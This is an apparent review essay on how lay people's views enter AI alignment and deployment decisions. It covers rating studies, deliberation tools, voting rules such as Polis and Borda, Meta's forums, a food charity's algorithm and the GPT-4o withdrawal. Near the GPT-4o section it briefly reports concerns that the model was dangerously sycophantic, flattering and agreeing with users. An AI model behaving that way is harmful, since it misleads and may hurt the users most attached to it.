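Different groups judge the same chatbot replies differently. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

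The researchers then trained seven models on each group's ratings separately. Training on ratings from women, liberals or white participants gave better scores than training on ratings from men, conservatives or Black participants, but only by 3.4 to 5 percentage points. People within each group also disagreed a great deal, so even with a perfectly balanced sample, the organiser still has to decide how to handle disagreement.

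That decision seemed to matter more. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's verdict on each reply, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. Participants would never see these technical settings. Some of the differences may be due to the amount of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 replies, so majority voting left less than a third as many examples to learn from, and the yes-or-no version dropped all the neutral ratings. A less toxic model also isn't necessarily closer to what the raters wanted.

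### Answers that nobody offers

Like the patients in the Quebec trial, people who rank chatbot replies choose from a fixed set of options, usually written by another model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but nobody will discover this if every option is secular.

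Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose one of four replies to each. The researchers had prepared three of the replies to differ in their values. For example, one might lean towards tradition, another towards secular reasoning, and the third might balance the two. The fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model.

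People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models of the time, and in English nearly all of them leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range on both dimensions.

The replies people are ordinarily asked to choose between reflect a narrow range of values. When a model wrote four replies independently, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised economic and physical security 30% of the time. Telling the model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

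Training worked much better with varied menus. Models trained on choices from ordinary menus barely moved towards whichever value the researchers tried to teach, while models trained on choices from varied menus beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the test shows what a model can learn from a menu but doesn't measure what people want.

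Zhang and colleagues used varied menus of replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. But someone still has to decide what counts as varied. A set of replies could cover both tradition and secularism and still leave out the view that a chatbot shouldn't answer the question at all.

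### Answers that people make up on the spot

Offering people better options doesn't help much if they have no settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, giving it the maximum score for harm in one wording and zero in another. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

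Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. People who contradicted themselves more often also tended to rate requests as less harmful. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself.

An organiser who asks each question once, in one wording, can't tell whether an answer reflects a conviction or the wording. But excluding people who answer inconsistently is a choice about whose views count, and in this case it would have made the standard for harm stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether excluding them would produce better models.

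### What changes when people deliberate

Deliberation can turn a minority view into a majority one. The best-known AI experiment on this tested Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) ran it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five, and published the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

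Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading drafts. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system produces revised drafts for another vote.

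Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they could not revise their statements after criticism, so this is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

Group members' opinions moved towards a common position, with the gap between the larger and smaller sides growing by about eight percentage points on average. This didn't happen in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. In a separate trial with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

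A poll of these people would have found minority support for easier asylum before the discussion and a narrow majority afterwards. It isn't obvious which figure a developer should use. People had thought harder by the end, but they had no experts or briefing, and a machine had chosen the statements they discussed. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved in the direction the machine's statements leaned, and found a weak association that could easily have been chance. The machine's influence was probably small, though the test can't rule it out.

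The system treated minority views fairly well by one measure. People who held them made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Yet opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes where a designer's choices affect the system. The original system did not ensure that the drafts covered a wide range of views. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The designer also picks the voting rule, and could pick one that gives minorities more weight.

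Other critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be organised to produce it. A developer might learn more from a clear account of why people disagree than from a statement everyone can tolerate.

*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because few people have time to keep returning to a long discussion. This could let many more people take part, but the organiser would be recording a model's predictions of what they would have said.

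### Two ways to count the same votes

Suppose 100 people vote on two statements about how a chatbot should behave. Sixty of them belong to group 1 and 40 to group 2.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in group 1 (60 people) | 57 | 36 |
| Agree in group 2 (40 people) | 8 | 24 |
| Total who agree | 65 | 60 |
| Group-aware consensus | 58/62 × 9/42 = 0.20 | 37/62 × 25/42 = 0.36 |

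Statement A wins a majority count by 65 to 60, but Statement B wins on group-aware consensus, the measure that Polis uses and that Anthropic's 2023 exercise borrowed. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplies those chances. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, part of Polis's documentation, each group's estimate is calculated by adding 1 to the number who agree and dividing by the number of votes plus 2. These additions stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score.

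The purpose is to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Most of group 2 rejects A, whereas 60% of each group accepts B, so B has a good claim to be the better rule for a chatbot that everyone uses. Supporters of A could fairly reply that more people agreed with them.

The formula divides by votes cast, not the group's size, so the table's figures assume that everyone voted. In practice, people see only some of the statements. If 20 of the 32 people in group 2 who oppose A never voted on it, A's score would rise to 58/62 × 9/22 = 0.38, and A would win. Missing votes matter much less if they are spread evenly between supporters and opponents.

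The Computational Democracy Project warns that the result also depends on how the software draws the groups. Suppose it divided the same 100 people differently, so that 39 of the 60 people in one group and 26 of the 40 in the other supported A, while B still had 36 and 24. A would now score 0.41 and beat B, without anyone changing a vote.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups and show that its formula can reward uneven support. With groups of 70 and 30 people, a statement that 60% of each group accepts scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, ignoring the formula's small additions. A statement with the same total support, from 30 of the 70 and all of the 30, scores 0.43 × 1 = 0.43. Remesh, another discussion platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so the evenly supported statement would win by 0.6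 to 0.43.

They propose instead dividing people once for each statement, into those who accept it and those who don't. A statement scores well if it gets support from both sides of many of these divisions. In their tests, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. The organiser still has some influence, because the statements on the list determine the divisions.

The rule for selecting statements matters less when people largely agree. In Anthropic's exercise, the gap between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed with a typical statement was about 75 percentage points. But Huang and colleagues kept statements that scored at least 0.723, close to the median of 0.70, so a different rule could have changed which statements qualified.

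Developers may also use a voting rule without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that standard training on people's preferences is equivalent to a Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Suppose 55 people rank three replies X, Y, Z and the other 45 rank them Y, Z, X. With two points for first place and one for second, Y gets 145 points and X gets 110, so Y wins even though a majority prefers X. That result may be reasonable, but developers ought to choose the rule deliberately.

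### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticised exercises like Anthropic's for producing agreement on vague statements such as "The AI should be fun". They designed the moral graph method to avoid counting votes for such statements, and tested it on 500 Americans with support from OpenAI's grant programme.

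Participants chose one of three requests to a chatbot, including one from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering the request, and summarised this on a "values card" that they could edit. It then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person in each story had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from highly ranked values.

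The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought their own value was placed fairly. There was also some evidence that the method could identify relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one question, but if the pattern held more widely, an organiser wouldn't need to pick the experts in advance.

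The method gives the organiser a great deal of influence through the stories participants read. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and participants then judged whether it was. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a convincing story might sway them. Showing half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction could test this. If both groups agreed with the story they saw, the recorded links between values would mainly reflect GPT-4's writing.

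The researchers' theory of values also limits what participants can contribute. They define a value as something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice, which excludes political positions. Someone who begins with "Abortion is murder" therefore answers questions until a more personal value emerges. Participants who began with such slogans felt as well represented as anyone else, but some of them may have wanted the chatbot to oppose abortion, which the graph cannot record.

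### Who turns the views into rules

Even an agreed list of principles leaves many decisions to whoever applies it. Two of the statements from Anthropic's exercise were that the AI should "state only proven facts" and that it should actively address historical injustices. A user who asks whether a country should pay reparations for slavery could get very different answers depending on which principle takes priority.

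*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes measuring this problem by holding the principles fixed and comparing the decisions that result from different ways of applying them. Suppose two principles favour one reply and a third, which has predicted people's choices most accurately, favours another. A majority vote selects the first reply, and a rule that follows the most accurate principle selects the second. A language model given only the list might select either. The more often these methods disagree, the more the written principles leave undecided.

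The more general the public's statements are, the more of the rule comes from the person or model that interprets them, and the less credit the public can take for a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted even their light merging and rewording of public statements among their "researcher degrees of freedom". OpenAI went further in 2025 by letting its staff and a model write the proposed rules.

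### What reduces the organiser's control

Organisers can reply that every method needs some framing, since somebody has to write the question. No way of combining the answers is neutral either. Suppose three people judge whether a chatbot's reply is accurate and whether it is kind, and agree that a good reply must be both. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only accurate, and one thinks it is only kind. Most of them then find the reply accurate and most find it kind, but most also find that it isn't good. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that for all but simple problems, no rule for combining answers can avoid such contradictions and also meet five other reasonable conditions, including treating everyone equally.

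An organiser must use some voting rule, but that doesn't justify every choice of rule. The organiser can calculate the results under several rules and publish them all. A statement that wins under every rule needs little further defence. If the winner changes with the rule, as with statements A and B, the organiser could explain the conflict to participants and ask which rule they consider fair.

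Similar checks work at other stages. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a few questions, which would take far fewer resources than repeating them all. Zhang and colleagues' varied menus need few extra resources compared with ordinary ones, and participants could also write their own answers. For systems like the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted votes and letting them correct any mistakes.

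They also suggest dividing a large exercise into layers. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. Ten clusters of ten tables would then look for agreement among those statements, and a final round would combine the clusters. People could inspect the result at each layer. But a view held by one person in ten would typically have one supporter at each table and might disappear in the first round.

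Disclosure is easier to arrange, but it leaves the organiser in control. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a "democratic system card" that describes how a system for consulting the public works and what it leaves out. Its example card for the Habermas Machine notes that the system does nothing to inform participants about the issue. Critics can use the card to support their objections, but nobody is required to act on them.

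Asking participants to approve the finished rules would limit the organiser more than any of these checks, because it would catch mistakes from every earlier stage. OpenAI didn't do this in 2025. It would take fairly little work, since people would read a few changed paragraphs instead of ranking hundreds of replies. A fresh sample should vote as well, because people who have spent an hour on an exercise may be reluctant to reject its results.

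## Whether lay people have changed decisions to deploy AI

Lay people have changed a few decisions about whether, where and how organisations use AI, but how much formal power they held does not reliably predict which decisions changed. In August 2025, ChatGPT users who had no vote got OpenAI to restore a model it had just withdrawn. Meta has consulted thousands of people at its Community Forums but credits them with only a handful of product choices, most of which it describes in general terms. A food charity in Pittsburgh gave its stakeholders votes in an algorithm, but the effect of those votes on deliveries has been shown only in a simulation. Local ballots on data centres, such as those held in the United States in November 2026, can give voters binding power over the buildings but not over how models behave.

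### Advice to Meta

Meta held its first Community Forum on chatbots over a weekend in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people took part, with 336 to 414 from each of Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants received arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed the proposals in small groups by video and questioned experts. They answered a survey before and after the forum, as did 1,108 people who didn't deliberate.

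| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use them if the user is informed | 78% → 78% | 77% → 74% | 73% → 84% | 67% → 75% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Prioritise standardised replies that don't rely on user data | 51% → 61% | 49% → 57% | 53% → 57% | 59% → 65% |

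Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's announcement of the results, wrote that support rose for using past conversations as long as people were informed. The share in favour was higher after deliberation than before in Spain and the United States, but slightly lower in Brazil and Germany. Only the version that also let users delete their history gained support in all four countries.

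The comparison group, which didn't deliberate, was meant to show whether the event itself had changed people's minds. But only 39% of the people invited to deliberate turned up, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey, so those who deliberated may have been more interested in AI than the comparison group. Weighting the results by characteristics such as age and education can't correct for a difference in interest.

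Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, describes three effects on the company's products. Participants' wish for transparency guided features such as notifications to users. Their support for chatbot memory informed Meta's strategy on what chatbots remember. The forum also helped a team of designers and product experts choose a more neutral default for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

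The claim about the neutral default is the most convincing of these, because the forum apparently helped a team choose between options, although Meta doesn't say what the alternative was. The claim about memory is weaker, because at least two-thirds of participants in every country already favoured memory with notice before they discussed it, and a chatbot company has commercial reasons to want the feature anyway. The forum is more likely to have influenced the conditions on memory, such as whether Meta tells users what its chatbots remember.

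Majorities in all four countries also wanted chatbots to prioritise standardised replies that don't rely on user data. Meta's account doesn't mention this result, though the neutral default may partly reflect it. When participants vote on 38 proposals and the results aren't binding, a company can truthfully cite the ones that suit its plans.

Meta makes a firmer claim about its 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, which had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries. Meta says the forum "played a direct role" in its decision to offer mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to people who build public virtual worlds. This is the most specific change that Meta attributes to any forum.

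As of March 2026, Meta had not named any product change that resulted from its two later forums on AI. In Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa supported agents that remember conversations and adapt to local culture. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum held with Microsoft, PayPal and three other companies. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, were wary of using agents for high-risk medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if users had to give final approval. A company could require such approval fairly easily, so this finding is worth following up.

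Meta's method of choosing topics also makes it harder to see whether a forum changed anything. Under this method, a suitable topic should affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product", so participants don't decide on a particular launch. The proposals in 2023 came under 12 questions, including how humanlike chatbots should be and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. None of the 12 was about whether Meta should release a chatbot.

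### British juries on explaining AI decisions

In 2018, the British government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. The two bodies sought views from citizens' juries and industry roundtables, according to the ICO's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*. One question was whether people should get the same information about decisions in criminal justice as in healthcare.

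The main message, according to WiredGov's *ICO launch explainable AI interim report*, was that people's reasons for wanting an explanation, and how much they need one, vary greatly with context. For example, a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may want to know what to do differently next time, while a patient with a suspected stroke may care more about a fast and accurate diagnosis.

The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit that worked on the juries in Coventry and Manchester, wrote that the juries' results were informing the guidance. This is plausible because the juries met before the ICO had published a draft. But the ICO drew its conclusions from both the juries and the roundtables, and companies also had reasons to prefer flexible advice over one rule for every case. The ICO then took comments on the draft from organisations and individuals, which were another source of changes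 (ICO, 2020).

Even if the jurors did persuade the ICO, organisations can ignore the resulting guidance, because the ICO's *Explaining AI in practice* offers good practice and is not a statutory code. The guidance has also been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025, according to the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. To show that the juries changed how anyone uses AI, a researcher would need to find advice that came from the jurors and an organisation that changed its explanations because of that advice.

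### Votes inside an algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food from shops and other donors and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, and one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but someone had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

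Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved to decide who should receive donations. They recruited 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty, size and the time since their last donation. A program then estimated from the answers how much weight that person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and then choose whichever of the two models represented them better.

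Ten of the 15 people who reached this stage chose the learned model, and five chose their own rule. One man preferred his rule even though it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

When a donation comes in, each participant's model votes on the participant's behalf by ranking all the eligible organisations, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count. A dispatcher sees the top 12 and makes the final choice.

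Participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They gave the staff the most mainly because the staff knew the whole operation. Under these weights, each of the three staff members had about 15 votes out of 100, and each of the eight recipient organisations had three.

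The staff could still be outvoted. For example, the staff's models might all rank a nearby shelter first, a pantry in a poor area second and a school third, while everyone else's rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter last. With two points for first place and one for second, the pantry would beat the shelter by 154 points (46 × 1 + 54 × 2) to 92 (46 × 2).

To see what difference the algorithm would make, Lee and colleagues ran it on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018. *WeBuildAI* reports these results:

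| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Gini index (0 means all receive the same, 100 means one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
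| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm shared donations more evenly, favoured poorer areas and shortened the typical drive. But much of this improvement may have come from using an algorithm at all. Dispatchers tended to remember organisations they had recently sent food to, a problem a computer doesn't have. Choosing recipients at random would have shared donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32.

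The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values mattered, because random choice wouldn't have produced it. The volunteers, donors and recipient organisations probably contributed to this shift, because their models tended to give most factors similar weight, while the staff's models put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and with random choice. They could have measured these groups' contribution by also running the algorithm with only the three staff models.

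The staff also learned from the process. They had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave as much weight to the recipients' needs. One employee began to question how much weight she gave to travel time. The people who eat the food took no part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

The researchers planned to test the system in the field next. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue uses, later introduced a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, after research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study. The tool first removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. Food Rescue Hero's description of the tool doesn't mention voting by stakeholders.

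So the live tool relies on the two factors that the staff had weighted most heavily, and leaves out local need, which other participants had also wanted to count. Local need seems to be the part of the 2019 algorithm that owed most to people outside the charity's staff. Food Rescue Hero says it left this out because not all the cities it serves have good data on food insecurity, and it hopes to add the data later.

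Seven years after the study, *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using a similar vote to govern AI systems built from many people's models. The researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally, so they have only proposed such a vote.

### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI agreed to restore it for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) says it took days.

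This is much stronger evidence that lay people changed a decision than Meta's accounts of its forums. OpenAI had already carried out its decision and then reversed it almost immediately, which left little time for anything else to change its mind. OpenAI (2026) also gives users' feedback as the reason. Some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

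OpenAI says the feedback also "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The protesters' influence on these changes is harder to judge, because a company that sells a chatbot would probably have worked on its personality anyway.

OpenAI's reversal on GPT-4o lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, and a podcast host told Altman during a live recording that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in, but OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

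OpenAI said its newer models now had the qualities people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That would be 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity among those who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

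The protesters probably had less leverage in February than in August. In August, many paying customers had lost a model they relied on and could threaten to cancel. By February, most had moved to newer models, so OpenAI could expect far fewer cancellations.

It's also unclear whether OpenAI should have given in the first time. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* mentions concerns that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. Some of the people most attached to such a model may be among those it harms, and if the concerns were right, the protest prolonged that harm.

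### Ballots on data centres

In November 2026, some American communities voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers that run AI models. If a measure is legally binding, a company can't reject the result the way Meta can reject a forum's advice.

But these votes were about buildings. A company that loses a vote in one town can look for a site elsewhere and run the same model there for the same users.

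Enough defeats could make computing scarcer and more expensive, which would slow the spread of AI. But voters would have no say over which uses suffered, and a shortage could hold back a hospital's diagnostic software as easily as a program that writes spam.

### How well formal power explains influence

| Case | Power that lay people had | Clearest effect | Basis for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2023 forum | Advice | A more neutral default for agents | Meta's own account |
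| British juries | Advice | Attention to context in explanations | Research that combined jurors' and companies' views |
| Food charity | Weighted votes, with a dispatcher making the final choice | More even deliveries and more food for poorer areas | A simulation |
| GPT-4o protest | No formal power | About six more months of access for subscribers | A rapid reversal that OpenAI attributes to users |
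| Data centre ballots | A vote that binds where the measure has legal force | Possible limits on construction, none on models | What such a measure can decide |

Formal power has not determined how much influence lay people had in these cases. The GPT-4o protesters had the least formal power, but their protest reversed a decision about a product that huge numbers of people used. The charity's stakeholders had votes and may never have redirected a single delivery. Ballots on data centres do link formal power to influence, since a company has to obey a binding result, but they aren't enough to show that the link holds in general.

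How much an organization would lose by ignoring people explains these cases better. OpenAI stood to lose subscribers in August 2025. Meta loses very little if it ignores one finding among 38, because few customers will read the results. The same explanation fits NICE's dispute over cancer drugs.

Still, formal power lasts longer than market pressure. OpenAI could take GPT-4o away again as soon as the protesters mattered less to its business, so Arnstein's objection to consultation, that it gives people no assurance, applies to market pressure too. Formal power also works for people who have nothing to withhold, such as someone who depends on a food pantry and can't threaten to go elsewhere.

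These cases can't show how often each kind of power works, because they aren't a representative sample. The GPT-4o protest is famous partly because it succeeded. OpenAI retired several other models from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o in February 2026, but its announcement gave a special explanation only for GPT-4o.

Opponents of binding votes can also argue that ballots change fewer decisions than their results suggest. Campaigners have most reason to organise a vote where they expect to win. Suppose they hold votes in 40 towns where most residents already oppose data centres, and win 39. If the councils in 30 of those 39 towns would have refused permission anyway, the ballots changed only nine decisions. A study of Brazil's consultations has a similar problem if patients write mainly about the refusals most likely to be reversed.

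This objection has some force, but it covers only the towns that voted. A council may turn down a data centre because it expects to lose a ballot, or a company may offer to pay for new power lines to avoid one. Ballots also matter most where officials and residents disagree, for example because a council wants the tax revenue. A fair test would compare towns with similar opinions, only some of which allow such votes.

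A second complaint is that a yes-or-no vote records too little of what voters think. A resident might accept a data centre that pays for its own power lines and doesn't use drinking water, but she can't express that in her vote unless the measure includes those conditions. The food charity's participants could express much finer judgements, since their models ranked every eligible organisation for every donation.

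However, detailed input gives the organiser more room to choose which views to act on. Meta could emphasise participants' support for memory and omit their support for standardised replies, while a company that loses a ballot has much less room to reinterpret the result. The bluntness of ballots is a bigger problem for rules about a model's behaviour, because a document like OpenAI's Model Spec covers far more situations than voters could consider individually. Voters could still decide a few disputed rules, such as whether a chatbot may remember conversations without telling the user.

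## How far the health evidence applies to AI, and what test would settle it

The health evidence is a better guide to when lay people influence decisions than to how often they do. AI developers have no cost-effectiveness ratio to satisfy, which leaves more room for the public's values, but most other differences between the two settings make a public panel less likely to influence decisions. A developer could measure that influence by having a panel advise on a randomly chosen half of its draft rules. The simplest version of this trial needs about 328 rules, more than OpenAI's Model Spec seems to contain, but a better design would need far fewer.

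### How the two settings differ

| Feature | NICE | OpenAI and Anthropic | Probable effect on lay influence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A public body | A company | Less for panels, more for paying customers |
| Draft for comment | Normal unless NICE approves outright | No fixed comment period | Less |
| Published reasons | For each decision | For many rules, but seldom for rejecting a suggestion | Slightly less |
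| Appeal | To a five-person panel | None | Less |
| Legal duty to consult | Yes, with exceptions | No equivalent | Less |
| Subject of the decision | Usually one treatment | A general rule | Fewer changes, but larger ones |
| People affected | Mainly patients with one condition | Up to a billion or more users | Less, except for organised groups |
| Cost measure | Cost per QALY | None | More |

### Companies, laws and appeals

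According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), Claude's constitution isn't a real constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) similarly complains that AI developers in general draft these documents in private and that no democratic process exists for contesting them. A company can therefore ignore a panel with few consequences.

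But a company can also agree to lay requests more easily than NICE can. NICE needs the health department's agreement before it adopts a method that raises costs, whereas OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of its subscribers' complaints. Private control probably makes lay influence more uneven, giving paying customers more and panels less.

A legal duty to consult would help people without market power, though it only guarantees them a hearing. For example, the British government had to consult on taking control of NICE's threshold, and it went ahead despite objections.

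In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a law could require of AI companies. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that it probably protects the parts of AI constitutions that express a company's values, so the government couldn't dictate them. They think a law could still make companies publish these documents and state whether they contain certain kinds of provision. By the same reasoning, a law might be able to require a factual list of what the public proposed and what the company did about it. It is more doubtful that a law could force the company to justify each refusal.

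Existing laws mostly require disclosure. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, according to the legal research group LawAI. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* explains that the EU's code of practice requires developers to send their specifications to the EU's AI Office. Neither requirement gives the public a say in the rules.

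A government has more freedom as a customer. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions. Companies could train models on other constitutions, but would be ineligible for federal contracts that required one of the three. This would give lay people power over any company that wanted those contracts. However, the first council would choose among finished documents, so a member who liked one text on honesty and another on privacy couldn't combine them.

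The lack of an appeal also weakens the public's position, though perhaps less than it seems, since the appeal that reopened the donanemab decision came from the drug's maker, not patients. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* proposes collective reporting, which would be the closest substitute in AI. Enough similar reports could be persuasive in the way a large patient survey is, but the company would still be judging reports about its own system.

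### Drafts and reasons

A draft shows people what they need to argue against. The ankylosing spondylitis society, for example, ran its second survey because it had read NICE's preliminary refusal. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is feedback on a version of its Model Spec that it has already published. VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave* reported that OpenAI would use such feedback to refine the first version, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that the next version had incorporated some of it.

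The best argument on the other side is that AI documents change often. *SpecEval* (2025) lists updates to the Model Spec in February and April 2025. A good comment left out of one version may get into the next a few months later, while a patient group may wait years for NICE to reconsider a drug.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes Anthropic's 2026 constitution as explaining at length why Claude should act as it does, which gives critics reasoning to respond to. But Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) found in *Living constitutions* that the document had become less modular than the 2023 list of principles. Someone could have asked Anthropic to add a line to that list, but to change the new text, she might have to work out which of several connected arguments to dispute.

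### General rules and a billion users

ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, according to McMullan and Frazier, so a single clause can affect far more people than any drug appraisal. Staff therefore have good reason to be cautious about a small panel's advice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that a principle most participants chose would also govern the model for people who disagreed with it.

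Participants also know less about a rule's effects on a billion strangers than patients know about their own illness. But the company's staff have less expertise to weigh against the public's view than a committee reviewing a drug trial does, because nobody is an expert on, for example, how everyone else wants a chatbot to discuss religion.

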